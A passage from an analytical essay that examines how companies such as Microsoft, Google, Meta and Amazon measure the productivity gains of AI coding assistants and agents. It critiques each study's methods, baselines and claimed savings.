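Companies can also randomise encouragement. A firm where everyone already has an agent could offer training to a randomly chosen half of its engineers, then estimate the agent's effect by dividing the difference in output between the two halves by the difference in use. Microsoft's reminder emails show that encouragement can change behaviour a lot. The method requires the training to affect output only through use of the agent, so a course that also taught engineers to write better tests would bias the estimate. Pressure from managers could also lead some engineers to use the tool mainly to please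 their managers, which the economists suspect happened at Accenture.

Companies can also still run trials with short timed tasks, because few engineers mind working without AI for two hours. These trials are better for testing code completion than for testing agents, which an engineer may leave running for much of a day while doing something else.

Companies can most easily randomise changes to tools that people already have. Google has used randomised trials to compare models and prompts, and Meta has used them to test AI-written fixes in code review. But as Heilman and colleagues point out, testing a new model version measures only the improvement over the old one. If engineers would merge 5.0 changes a week without AI, 6.0 with the current agent and 6.1 with its replacement, even a perfectly run trial of the replacement would measure only the latest gain of less than 2%, not the 20% gain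 from the current agent.

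## What company logs show about output

A firm that can't find engineers willing to work without AI can still study logs of the work they did with it. Such studies usually measure throughput, the number of code changes an engineer merges in a given time. Microsoft's researchers count a pull request only if the team completes it within 28 days of its creation, so a pull request opened in the last week of a study has the same chance of being counted as one opened in the first week.

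Unlike lines of code or accepted suggestions, merged changes are finished work. But counting them gives a one-line fix the same weight as a new service, and it leaves out design, mentoring and meetings. The count also depends on how a team works. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) reports that nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 pull requests on 21 October 2026, or about 135 each. Agents wrote most of the code, and automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change. Developers in Microsoft's first Copilot trial had averaged 0.86 pull requests a week before they got the tool. At that rate, 135 would take three years, but this doesn't mean that each of the nine engineers did three years' work in a day. Merge counts are a useful comparison only where the size of a change, and the way a team handles it, stay roughly the same.

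### Keen engineers and busy weeks

If a firm's logs show that heavy users of an AI tool merge six changes a week and light users merge four, the heavy users may have been more productive before they started using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern at a software company that set out to double its output with AI, where early adopters were far ahead of their colleagues before they adopted it.

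Comparing the same engineer across different weeks removes this confusion, but a harder problem remains because her free time also varies from week to week. In a week without meetings, Ana, the engineer from the earlier example, may use the tool more and merge more changes even if the tool is useless.

### Microsoft's study of Copilot in the editor

Heilman and colleagues tried to remove both confusions from the records of 16,223 software engineers in Microsoft's Cloud+AI organisation. The records cover 43 weeks, from late February to late December 2025. For each week, the researchers counted the suggestions Copilot showed each engineer, the suggestions the engineer accepted and the prompts the engineer sent. They called the total "interactions" and divided the weeks with any interactions into three groups of about equal size. They dropped weeks with under ten hours of computer activity as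 probable leave, and analysed 413,732 engineer-weeks.

Their first idea was to divide pull requests by coding hours. That assumes that twice the hours produce twice the pull requests, and the logs showed otherwise, because output rose more slowly as hours increased. They used a Poisson regression instead, a standard model for counts, which also handles weeks with no pull requests:

```
ln E(pull requests) = α + δ + 0.021 × coding hours + 0.031 × browser hours
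                      + 0.190 × Low + 0.332 × Moderate + 0.340 × High
```

- E(pull requests) is the number that the model expects one engineer to create in one week and complete within 28 days.
- α is a separate number for each engineer. It captures whatever stays the same about her all year, such as her skill.
- δ is a separate number for each week. It captures whatever affects everyone at once, such as a public holiday.
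- Coding hours are the time she was active in a code editor, and browser hours the time she was active in a web browser.
- Low, Moderate and High are switches. High equals 1 in a week of high Copilot use and 0 in any other week. In a week without Copilot, all three are 0.

The formula predicts a logarithm, so the multiplier for high use is e^0.340, or 1.405. It therefore predicts 40.5% more pull requests in a week of high Copilot use than in a week with the same hours and no Copilot.

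| Copilot use | Interactions in the week | Share of weeks | Pull requests compared with no use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.5% | – |
| Low | 1–41 | 22.6% | 21.0% more |
| Moderate | 42–164 | 22.5% | 39.4% more |
| High | 165 or more | 22.4% | 40.5% more |

If Ana would complete 2.0 pull requests in a week with 15 hours of coding and no Copilot, the model predicts 2.4 with low use and 2.8 with moderate or high use. The 40.5% estimate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so any serious error must come from the comparison itself.

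### Holding coding time fixed

Including hours worked in the formula accounts for busy weeks, but it also means the model estimates how many more pull requests an engineer completes per hour. Heilman and colleagues call this an efficiency effect, and the engineer's total output may change by a different amount.

Imagine that Ana codes for 20 hours a week and each pull request takes her five hours, so she completes four. Copilot cuts the time for each one to four hours. What happens to her total depends on what she does with the time she saves:

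| Ana's week with Copilot | Coding hours | Pull requests | Gain at equal hours | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She codes as long as before | 20 | 5 | 25% | 25% more |
| She stops once four are done | 16 | 4 | 25% | None |
| She enjoys it and codes longer | 24 | 6 | 25% | 50% more |

Heilman and colleagues suggest that their estimate of 40.5% is conservative, since Copilot might both raise output per hour and free up hours. In the example, though, these are the same saving, which Ana can take as extra pull requests or as spare time. The estimate is a lower limit on the rise in total pull requests only if Copilot doesn't reduce coding hours. Heilman and colleagues state a similar condition, that engineers don't systematically move the time they save to other kinds of work.

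The formula also makes poor predictions for weeks with little coding. It predicts that Ana will complete 1.5 pull requests in a week when she never opens an editor, only 27% fewer than in a week with 15 hours of coding. The true figure is probably much lower. Copilot's logs in this study come from code editors, so every week without an editor is also a week without Copilot. If the predictions for those weeks are too high, the estimated effect of Copilot will wrongly include some of the difference between them and other weeks. Comparing high use with low use avoids most of this problem and gives a difference of 16%. Repeating the analysis on weeks with at least some coding would show how much of the larger figure remains.

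Interactions are also an imperfect measure because they depend on the kind of work an engineer is doing. Copilot offers completions as an engineer types, so an hour of writing new code produces more of them than an hour of reading old code or looking for a bug. An engineer could spend 15 hours in her editor in each of two weeks but do most of her typing in the second. She could then have more interactions and finish more pull requests that week even if the suggestions didn't help her.

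### The seven checks

Heilman and colleagues ran seven further analyses, most of which test whether something other than Copilot's help could explain the pattern.

Engineers might be more productive in weeks when they are keen on AI in general. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis with use of Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Teams and Outlook, which gives an engineer little help in completing a pull request, in place of coding use. It barely predicted output, with estimates close to zero and output only about 3% higher at the highest level of use. General enthusiasm for AI is therefore an unlikely explanation for the link between coding use and output. The test is less able to rule out the effect of easier coding work, because an engineer's use of AI for email doesn't depend on whether that week's bug is easy to fix.

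Shared deadlines, which could also raise both Copilot use and output, can't explain much of the increase. If they did, an engineer's heavy Copilot use should coincide with more pull requests from her teammates, but their output rose by only 1–2%, compared with 20–40% for her own. This comparison doesn't rule out the effect of an easy assignment that only one member of the team received.

Engineers also don't appear to have been splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The researchers counted the files changed in each Azure DevOps pull request. Pull requests that changed seven or more files increased the most, by 11%, 47% and 70% at low, moderate and high use. If splitting were the explanation, the smallest pull requests should have increased the most. AI tools might exaggerate the rise in large pull requests, since adding tests and documentation can turn a five-file change into a seven-file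 one, but this wouldn't increase the total number of pull requests.

Another check excluded pull requests that changed only documentation or configuration files, because such changes tend to be easy. The gains for the rest were 21%, 51% and 58%, so a shift towards easy work of this kind doesn't explain them.

The check on code review is harder to interpret. Engineers reviewed more of their colleagues' code in heavy-Copilot weeks, so the researchers reasonably conclude that they didn't write more code just by reviewing less. But an assistant that helps people write code has no obvious way to make them review more, unless they spend the time it saves on reviewing. The result looks a little like engineers were simply having weeks in which they got more of everything done, which is the explanation the study was trying to rule out.

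In the sixth check, neither Copilot use in the previous week nor use in the following week predicted more pull requests, so a productive spell lasting several weeks is unlikely to explain the result. In the seventh, the researchers measured use by the number of days an engineer used Copilot, and the gain was 54% at four or more days.

None of these checks proves the assumption the study depends on, which is that nothing else affects both how much an engineer uses Copilot and how many pull requests she completes once the model controls for the engineer, the week, and the hours of coding and browsing. Heilman and colleagues say that easier tasks or bursts of motivation could violate this assumption, and that only a randomised experiment could settle the matter.

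### Who took up command-line agents

Microsoft's early-2026 study of command-line agents covers tens of thousands of engineers and two tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI (command-line interface). Microsoft's researchers first examined who tried Copilot CLI and who kept using it. They left Claude Code out of this part because Microsoft hadn't offered it to everyone on the same terms.

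The best predictor of whether an engineer tried Copilot CLI in a given week was whether her peers already had, especially those in the wider group under her manager's manager. The odds of trying it were 54% higher among engineers with the most exposure through colleagues they shared code reviews with. If 20 in 100 engineers would otherwise have tried it, that would mean about 28 in 100. Engineers also tended to use it more when their managers did, perhaps because some managers told people to try it. The researchers can't separate the influence of peers from the tendency of similar people to work together.

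An engineer counted as having stayed if she used the tool on at least five of her first 14 days. Trying it and staying with it had different causes. Engineers who already used Copilot in their editors were more likely to try the command-line version but less likely to stay, possibly because they had a familiar tool to go back to. Job grade mattered only a little. Junior engineers had 13–14% lower odds of trying it than mid-level ones, engineers one grade above mid-level had 22% higher odds, and managers didn't differ detectably.

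Compared with the least active engineers, those who had been merging two or more pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying the tool and 31% higher odds of continuing to use it. The second difference may be partly because someone who codes every day can reach five days of use more easily than someone who codes twice a week. Busy engineers were more common among users from the start, so directly comparing users' output with everyone else's would have overstated the tools' benefit.

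### Building a comparison group

To avoid that mistake, the researchers built a synthetic control, using a method that Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, developed at Google to measure the effect of advertising campaigns. At Microsoft it worked like this:

1. The researchers took engineers who used either tool between 5 and 11 January 2026, and calculated how many pull requests they merged per person each day from October 2024 onwards.
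2. They sampled engineers who had never used either tool, divided them at random into ten groups, and calculated the same daily figure for each group. Both adopters and non-users had to have merged at least two pull requests in the four weeks before the rollout.
3. A statistical model learned from the 461 days before 5 January how to predict the adopters' output from that of the ten groups.
4. The model then used the ten groups' actual output over the next 115 days to predict what the adopters would have merged without the tools.
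5. The difference between the adopters' real output and this prediction is the estimated effect.

As a simplified example, suppose there are two comparison groups, and the adopters' daily output is usually about 0.6 times group A's plus 0.5 times group B's, according to the model. One day in March, group A merges 0.5 pull requests per person and group B merges 0.4, so the model predicts 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 for the adopters. If they actually merge 0.62, the estimated gain is 24%.

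Over the whole period, the estimated gain on top of the older AI tools was 24.0%, with a 95% credible interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The estimate was 29.4% in February and 20.0% from March to late April, but the two intervals overlap so much that the drop may be due to chance. If the gain came only from the tools' novelty, it should have faded more clearly, although four months is too short to rule out a slower decline.

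The method works only if the old relationship between the two sets of engineers would have continued without the new tools. As a test, the researchers pretended that the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025, a date for which the method should have found no effect. The estimated effect was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%. This test can't rule out a bias of five or six points, but it would probably have detected one large enough to explain the whole 24%.

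However, the test with a false date cannot detect a difference between the groups that began in January. The comparison group consists of people who never used either tool, and it could include someone who moved to a planning job that month and so had little reason to try one. Her output would have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI, and the model would then have predicted too little output for the adopters, who were all at work and trying a coding tool in the second week of January. The test would have missed this because she was still writing code in October.

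Dividing the non-users at random also wasted one of the method's strengths. Brodersen and colleagues designed it to select the comparison series that best track the group under study, but ten random samples of the same population differ only by chance, which leaves little basis for selection. Groups based on product would have been more informative. If many adopters worked on a product that was about to launch, for instance, non-users on the same product might have shown the same surge in output.

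The comparison group also has to be unaffected by the tools. Brodersen and colleagues give the example of an American advertising campaign that also raises sales in Canada, so using Canada as the comparison understates the campaign's effect. Similarly, an adopter at Microsoft who repairs a shared test system could help non-users, which would make the tools look less effective than they are. But adopters also send their colleagues more code to review, which could slow non-users down and make the tools look more effective than they are.

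### More days of use

The researchers also compared each adopter's output across weeks, using a model similar to the one in the Copilot study. This model measures use by the number of days an engineer used a command-line agent that week, and it doesn't include coding or browser hours. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks with three days of use, and 50.1% more in weeks with five or more, than in weeks without these tools.

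Engineers who used the tools more may have benefited more from them. Several told the researchers that they now worked on more than one thing at a time, and one had split a huge test project into five files, which the engineer would not have attempted before. But an engineer who works only three days in a week can't use a tool on five. Using the tools five days a week was associated with about 30% more pull requests than using them three days a week. Five working days are 67% more than three, so attendance alone could explain the rise from three days to five if many of the weeks with three days of use were short working weeks.

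Junior engineers and senior managers seemed to gain more than people in the middle grades, and new and very long-serving staff gained more than those with 5 to 15 years at Microsoft. The gain was especially large for people in their first year. They may still have been settling in, even though the researchers excluded anyone with less than six months at the company when they first used a tool.

### Copilot CLI and Claude Code

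For engineers who used only one of the two tools, the researchers compared weeks when each engineer used it at all with weeks when that engineer didn't. Copilot CLI users merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tool (95% confidence interval 23.0% to 26.8%), and Claude Code users merged 11.4% more (9.4% to 13.6%).

This is surprising because Claude Code was generally preferred in public comparisons at the time for work an agent does on its own. The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses and pushes developers back* reports that Copilot CLI was also less popular inside Microsoft than Claude Code and lacked some of its features.

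The researchers offer two explanations. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it probably adapted Copilot CLI's harness to the way its engineers work, whereas it was only a customer for Claude Code. Or engineers may have used the two tools for different work. If they trusted Claude Code more and therefore gave it the harder jobs, each pull request would have taken longer and the tool would have looked worse. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) warns of this problem in comparisons between models.

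Hua avoided this problem by studying a US export control directive that made one of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5, unavailable for 19 days in June 2026. Most of the 297 affected developers switched to a model that scored about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was just 1.4 percentage points higher with the stronger model, and the interval included zero. Most developers in the sample merged their own pull requests, so the merge rate is a weak test of quality. Still, the small difference makes a better model an unlikely explanation for why one tool's gain at Microsoft was more than twice the other's. GitHub Copilot can also run Anthropic's models, so some engineers in both groups may have used the same one.

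The two groups may also have contained different kinds of people. The researchers selected users by activity rather than job title, and Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI* reports that Microsoft had opened Claude Code to project managers and designers as well as developers. A comparison based on "any use" also doesn't account for how often people used each tool. If people typically used Copilot CLI four days a week and Claude Code two, the Copilot CLI group would show a larger gain even if the tools were equally good. Comparing weeks with the same number of days of use would be fairer.

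Microsoft was reportedly cancelling most of its Claude Code licences by late May 2026 (Angelo, 2026, *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem*). The Decoder's sources say that saving money was a major reason, so the cancellations don't confirm that Copilot CLI was the better tool.

### Why one curve flattens and the other steepens

In the 2025 study, the gain was barely larger at high use than at moderate use, but in the 2026 study most of the gain came in weeks with more than three days of use.

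| | Copilot in the editor, 2025 | Command-line agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of use | Interactions in the week | Days of use in the week |
| Hours of work held fixed | Yes | No |
| Gain with lighter use | 21% at 1–41 interactions | 15% at three days |
| Gain with heavier use | 39% at 42–164; 41% at 165 or more | 50% at five or more days |

Heavy use might raise output more with agents than with completion, since an engineer can set several agents to work at once. But the two studies measured use too differently for their curves to show this. An engineer stuck on a difficult problem may send dozens of prompts and finish nothing, which would flatten a curve based on interactions. A curve based on days of use rises partly because people who work more days finish more. Heilman and colleagues describe days of use as largely a stand-in for days spent coding. When they measured Copilot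 by days of use, their top figure rose from 41% to 54%, even with hours held fixed. Applying both measures to the same engineers and the same tool would show how much of the difference in shape remains.

### An easier mix of tasks

Neither study can rule out that engineers use AI more in weeks when their work is easier. Suppose Ana spends 36 hours on code changes every week. A hard change takes her six hours and an easy one takes four. She uses an agent only for easy changes, and it saves her no time.

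| Days Ana uses the agent | Hard changes | Easy changes | Total | Compared with no use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | – |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 17% more |
| 5 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 50% more |

A tool that does nothing can therefore produce a result close to the reported 15% and 50%. Holding Ana's skill and hours fixed wouldn't change this result, because they are the same in every row. The result also doesn't require any change in her teammates' output. If her easy changes rename something across nine files, they would even count as large pull requests containing real code.

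Engineers tend to choose tasks that suit AI tools. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that experienced developers found agents suitable for straightforward, repetitive work and less suitable as tasks became more complex. Some developers in METR's follow-up trial said they had started to attempt different kinds of tasks with agents, choosing ones that suited the tools' strengths.

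The bias could also make the studies understate the benefit. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of developers said they worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier. If those tasks are mostly quick fixes, weeks without AI would contain many tiny pull requests, which would make output without AI look higher. An engineer who takes on a big job only because she has an agent may also merge fewer changes that week while getting more done.

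A real gain is still more likely than none. The synthetic control also showed an increase, close to the 26% from the randomised trials of the older Copilot, and its result doesn't depend on which weeks an engineer chooses to use AI. A firm could measure how much of the apparent gain comes from easier work by asking engineers, before they decide whether to use AI, to estimate how long each task would take by hand, and then comparing weeks with similar estimates.

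## Migrations and other work handed to AI

Handed-over work consists of bounded tasks, such as replacing an old data type across a codebase, that AI carries out and people check. The engineer receives a whole code change and decides whether to merge, repair or discard it, whereas code completion helps with small parts of a change she is already writing. Many handed-over tasks are migrations, which move existing code to a new data type, library or language version.

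A firm can easily count the files that need changing, the changes AI drafted and how many of those its engineers merged. Estimating how long the work would have taken by hand is much harder, and some of it might never have been done without AI. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI helped Google finish complex migrations that had stalled for several years. Because firms tend to compare the AI's work with an estimate of the manual work, the savings they report depend heavily on that estimate.

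### Google's migration method

Google Ads gives each user, merchant and campaign an ID number. Many of these IDs were 32-bit integers, which can't go above 2,147,483,647, so Google has been converting them to 64 bits before the numbers run out.

Changing an ID from 32 to 64 bits takes one line in its definition, but other code may depend on the old size. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a toy shop whose software reads the first bit of a toy's ID to tell when the toy was made. The code shifts a 32-bit ID by 31 places to reach that bit, but it has to shift a 64-bit ID by 63. If an engineer overlooks the 31, the code still compiles but gives wrong answers.

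Their system works through one ID at a time:

1. **Find the places to change.** Kythe, Google's index of how pieces of code refer to each other, lists every reference to the ID, then references to those references, up to five steps away. This deliberately finds too many places.
2. **Sort them.** Simple rules mark some places as certain to need a change and others as irrelevant. An engineer decides about any that the rules can't classify.
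3. **Prompt the model.** A version of Gemini fine-tuned on Google's code receives the whole file, the suspect line numbers and a few sentences of plain English. These tell it to make the ID 64-bit and to use very large IDs in the tests. It may edit other lines in the file too.
4. **Check the result.** The system discards an edit that only changes spacing or that isn't valid code. It asks the model whether the edit was necessary, and discards it if the answer is no. Then it builds the software and runs the tests, which cost the most.
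5. **Retry.** The model makes three attempts at each file, and the system picks at random among those that succeed. If none does, an engineer makes the change by hand.
6. **Review.** An engineer inspects and corrects the changes, then sends them to the owners of the code for approval.
7. **Roll out.** When an ID affects many teams, they release the changes slowly and watch for faults. The system doesn't help with this step.

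The system runs every night until no places are left to edit. Nikolov and colleagues describe a broader toolkit that also tries several prompts in parallel and returns build errors and failed tests to the model for repair. In both systems, conventional software does most of the searching and checking, and the model mainly writes the edits.

### A year of ID migrations

Three developers used the system to migrate 39 IDs over twelve months. They merged 595 code changes containing 93,574 edits, which Ziftci and colleagues count in characters. The model generated 74.45% of the changes and 69.46% of the edits. The first percentage includes every change that the model started, even if a developer then reworked it:

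| Who wrote the code change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 214 | 36% |
| The model, then a developer | 229 | 38% |
| A developer alone | 152 | 26% |

The three largest migrations account for 67% of the edits, so they largely determine the second percentage. The model did poorly in Dart, a programming language that was scarce in its training data, and some files were too long for it. It also sometimes reformatted code or added comments instead of making the change. Other manual work had causes outside the model. For example, the system rejected a correct edit if a test was already failing for an unrelated reason.

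The three developers estimated that the system halved the total time a migration took compared with their earlier attempts, but nobody had tracked the hours, and the developers had helped shape the system through their feedback. One earlier migration, of a single ID by hand, had taken about two years, but that is a poor basis for comparison with 39 IDs that needed anything from 23 to 23,800 characters of edits. Nikolov and colleagues say the estimate includes review time, but the developers can't have known very precisely how long their 306 reviewers took.

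Ziftci and colleagues note that the estimate is roughly in line with the model's share of the edits. This is weak support for the estimate, because writing edits is only part of a migration. Suppose a migration takes 100 hours by hand, with 30 spent finding the places to change, 30 editing, and 40 on testing, review and rollout. A model that did 70% of the editing instantly would save 21 hours. The other 29 hours needed to reach the estimated 50% would have to come from steps such as the automatic search and testing. The developers praised both, and they valued the search even for changes they wrote themselves. Some of the saving may therefore have been possible without a language model.

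### Google's other migrations

Nikolov and colleagues call their paper an experience report rather than a research study. They counted a migration as a success if AI saved at least half the time needed for the whole job, including review and rollout. This test is more demanding than counting the characters AI wrote, but it is only as reliable as the estimate of how long the job would have taken without AI.

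One group of teams used the toolkit to move old tests from version 3 to version 4 of JUnit, a Java testing library. In three months they migrated 5,359 files and changed more than 149,000 lines, and engineers merged about 87% of the AI's code unchanged. Reviewers couldn't keep up, so the teams limited the number of changes they generated each week. The paper doesn't report how long this migration would have taken by hand, so these figures don't measure the time saved.

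The reported saving for a migration between two Java date and time libraries was 89%. Technical leads estimated this figure by looking at a set of AI-written changes and comparing the experience with working by hand. It covers only small groups of interdependent files. Large groups, which need careful ordering and coordination with reviewers, were still causing problems, so the saving for the whole migration could be much lower.

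### The migration that went six times faster

In April 2026 Pichai said that agents and engineers had completed a particularly complex migration "six times faster than was possible a year ago with engineers alone" (Jacobs, *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*). *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) reports that the migration moved AI models from TensorFlow to JAX. Both are Google frameworks for building AI models, but they work so differently that engineers often have to restructure the code.

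The underlying measurements are in a technical paper, Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration*. Their system uses one agent to plan the migration, a second to divide the plan into manageable pieces, and a third to write and test the code. They timed it on two models that engineers had already migrated by hand:

| Model | By hand | Reviewing and fixing the AI's code | Speed-up |
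|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | About 16 hours | About 2 hours | 8× |
| Larger | About 32 hours | About 5 hours | 6.4× |

This baseline is better than a general impression of earlier projects because it refers to specific completed work. The comparison understates the system's advantage in one respect, since the AI wrote unit tests and the engineers working by hand didn't. For small open-source models, though, experts estimated a speed-up of only 1.7 times, partly because reading the AI's code takes some time no matter how short the manual job would have been.

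Two models are very few, and they may have been unusually favourable. The team had written part of the system's instructions by studying two hand-migrated models from YouTube, one moderately complex and one extremely complex. The two timed models fit that description. If they are the same ones, the system had instructions based on the finished answers. On the two largest models in a separate test set, its code satisfied only 65% and 59% of the items on a checklist of what a complete migration should contain. An engineer would have had to supply the rest. (A single agent without the planning or the special instructions managed 9% and 22%, which is good evidence that the harness mattered.)

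The hours in the table also cover only the work of producing a model that engineers could train. Many of the migrated models weren't yet in use, and debugging problems in training or speed was left for future work. If coding took 32 hours of a 100-hour migration and fell to 5, the whole migration would take 73 hours, or about 1.4 times as fast. Rogers and Ranganathan say work that used to take several months now takes a few weeks. They may mean a larger job than the one in the table, where even the slower manual migration took about four working days.

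Pichai's baseline was "engineers alone", but Google's engineers already had AI tools a year earlier. The sixfold figure doesn't measure how much the new system improved on those tools.

### WhatsCode at WhatsApp

Meta's WhatsApp has handed smaller and more varied jobs to AI. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 months of using an internal tool that produced more than 3,000 accepted code changes.

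In 2023 WhatsCode matched privacy requirements written in ordinary language with automatic checks. This raised the share of requirements with automatic checks from 15% to 53%. In 2024 it began following a fixed sequence of steps to fix problems flagged by linters, which are programs that scan code for known faults. By 2025 it was an agent that could also write tests, remove code left over from finished experiments and help build features. About 20% of WhatsApp's engineers used it each week.

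Acceptance rates for the 11 kinds of linter fix ranged from 9% to 100%. These rates count whole code changes that people merged, rather than suggestions accepted in an editor. Both extremes are based on very few merged changes, four at 9% and 15 at 100%. Among the larger groups, engineers merged 83% of the fixes for an unsafe library called `power_shell`, but only 31% of those for a common pattern in Android code.

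Some of that gap comes from who reviewed the fixes, and a low acceptance rate can mean that nobody looked at the code. A dedicated team reviewed the `power_shell` fixes, whereas the Android fixes went to code owners across the organisation, who often ignored them. The system eventually abandoned the ignored changes and created them again, which lowered the acceptance rate further.

The 83% also leaves out every change that a person edited. WhatsCode produced 632 changes for `power_shell`. Engineers merged 252 untouched, took over and edited another 312, and abandoned 68, of which 16 were duplicates. The same results support three quite different rates:

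| What counts as success | Successes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged exactly as the AI wrote it | 252 | 632 | 40% |
| The same, excluding duplicates and changes that people edited | 252 | 304 | 83% |
| Merged with or without human edits | 564 | 632 | 89% |

Most of the human edits were minor, such as fixing names or formatting, so the 40% figure understates how useful the tool was. But the 89% figure doesn't measure how much work people did on the 312 changes they took over.

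Across all tasks, Mao and colleagues say, people approved the AI's work with little or no modification in 60% of cases and took it over to revise it in 40%. They describe this split as consistent across tasks and over time, but their own counts suggest otherwise. Of the merged `power_shell` changes, 45% were untouched, compared with 37% (108 of 290) for the privacy work. The overall figure could still be right, but it would be a poor guide to what another firm should expect from a particular task.

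Mao and colleagues also chose tasks that the business needed and that AI seemed able to do, and they acknowledge that this may make AI look more effective than it would on randomly chosen work. They think conventional tools could have fixed some of the linter problems with a little effort, but nobody had built them. In those cases, AI's main advantage was being easier to set up.

### RACER at Meta

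Meta's RACER does similar tasks on a much larger scale. Engineers write a runbook, a reusable prompt with the instructions and limits for one kind of task, such as deleting unused code or moving to a new framework. RACER makes the change in an isolated environment, runs checks and submits the result. If a check fails or a reviewer leaves a comment, it revises the code. It can also find problems on Meta's code-quality dashboards, create its own tasks and assign reviewers.

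According to Adams and colleagues, Meta was merging about 3,000 of RACER's changes a week, 59% of them (roughly 1,800) without human revision. They also report that Meta allows some changes to merge without human review. Changes merged without human revision may still involve human work, since a reviewer can write several comments and leave RACER to make the corrections.

Adams and colleagues don't say how many of RACER's changes engineers abandoned, or how many hours it saved. We can't work out the hours saved from the weekly total alone, because it may include chores that no engineer would otherwise have done, like the small repairs that Anthropic's staff reported.

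### Amazon's 4,500 developer-years

Amazon claims the largest time savings. In August 2024 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the company had used its AI assistant, Amazon Q, to upgrade internal applications to Java 17, a newer version of the programming language. In the post, which Willison quotes, Jassy said the average upgrade had fallen from typically 50 developer-days to a few hours, saving 4,500 developer-years. He also said that Amazon had upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months, and that developers had accepted 79% of the AI's code changes without editing them.

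In *Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone*, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, explains that it estimated its total by counting the dependencies it had migrated (the libraries each application relies on), not by timing people. It reckoned that one dependency typically takes a developer a day or more by hand, and that many applications have dozens. AWS calls the estimate conservative.

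The total of 4,500 developer-years works out to about 39 eight-hour days for each of 30,000 applications. Cloud Wars reports that Jassy put the number of applications at more than 30,000. In a later announcement, AWS equated 1,009,000 hours with 483 developer-years, or about 2,090 hours a year. At that rate, 4,500 developer-years is 9.4 million hours.

Amazon had earlier given a much lower figure for manual work. In late 2023, AWS's *Upgrade your Java applications with Amazon Q Code Transformation (preview)* said that developers could previously spend two to three days upgrading each application, though it also referred to upgrades that took weeks. The choice of baseline changes the total enormously:

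| Days saved per application | Basis | Developer-years saved on 30,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lower manual estimate from 2023 | 230 |
| 3 | Higher manual estimate from 2023 | 345 |
| 39 | Implied by Amazon's total | 4,500 |
| 50 | Jassy's typical manual upgrade | 5,700 |

A total near 4,500 requires the typical application to have dozens of dependencies that each take a full day, and developers to get no faster with practice. But someone who has upgraded a library in one application can reuse much of that work in the next. A company with 30,000 upgrades to do would also have had a strong reason to automate the repetitive parts without AI. Amazon's tool partly relies on OpenRewrite, an open-source program that updates code according to fixed rules.

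The estimate also assumes that people would otherwise have done all these upgrades. AWS describes the saving as 4,500 years of work for more than a thousand developers. If there were close to a thousand developers, each would have spent over four years on nothing but Java upgrades. Amazon would more likely have left many applications on the old version for longer.

Some of the saving may also have come from how Amazon organised the work. AWS's *Accelerate application upgrades with Amazon Q Developer agent for code transformation* describes a central team that chose the applications most likely to succeed, automated part of the remaining manual work and set deadlines. Two customers reported much smaller gains than Amazon's drop from 50 days to a few hours. An insurance company tried the tool on four applications and estimated that it sped up the work by 36%. A financial firm prepared for about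 three weeks and then reported saving 42% of the time on 20 applications, or 24 hours each. If Amazon had also saved 24 hours, or three working days, per application, its total saving would be the 345 developer-years in the table.

More recent models still fail at some upgrades of this kind. In *MigrationBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 public Java projects, selected partly for difficulty. It succeeded in 72% of basic upgrades to Java 17 and 53% of more thorough ones. Amazon's applications may well have been easier, but an average of a few hours per upgrade is unlikely if people had to finish many of them by hand.

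Amazon repeated the figure of 4,500 developer-years in a December 2024 press release on Business Wire, calling it a saving "compared to what it would have taken previously". It has since published running totals of the time saved by customers of AWS Transform, a migration service launched in May 2025. According to AWS, the total rose from 483 developer-years to 810 by May 2026, and its product page now gives 1,674. By Amazon's count, then, thousands of customers doing many kinds of migration have saved a little over a third of what Amazon claims to have saved in a few months on its own Java upgrades. The totals may rest on different methods, but the gap is another reason to think that the 2024 baseline was too high. Amazon's true saving may have been large but in the hundreds of developer-years rather than the thousands.

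The company also reported annual savings of $260 million, which it estimated from the number of servers it could remove because Java 17 runs faster. The savings come from the upgrade itself, so engineers working by hand would eventually have achieved them too, but AI brought them forward.

Amazon could have measured the time saved with a fairly small trial. It could have chosen 200 of the 30,000 applications at random, had engineers upgrade half of them without the AI tool, and recorded the hours spent on each. Migrations suit such a trial better than everyday coding does because the company can randomly assign applications instead of engineers, so no engineer has to give up AI for the rest of her work.

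## Code review and quality after AI speeds up writing

In Google's JUnit migration, AI wrote changes faster than engineers could review them. Code doesn't help customers until reviewers accept it, the company releases it and it works in practice. Time saved in writing code can be lost at any of these later stages.

Suppose the engineer from the invoice example used to spend four hours writing a change, which then took 20 hours to get through review and tests. With an agent she writes it in one hour, but the total time falls only 12.5%, from 24 hours to 21. If her colleagues start using agents too and the wait for a reviewer grows by three hours, the change merges no sooner than it did before. If a hurried reviewer then misses a mistake, customers are worse off.

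### From lines of code to releases

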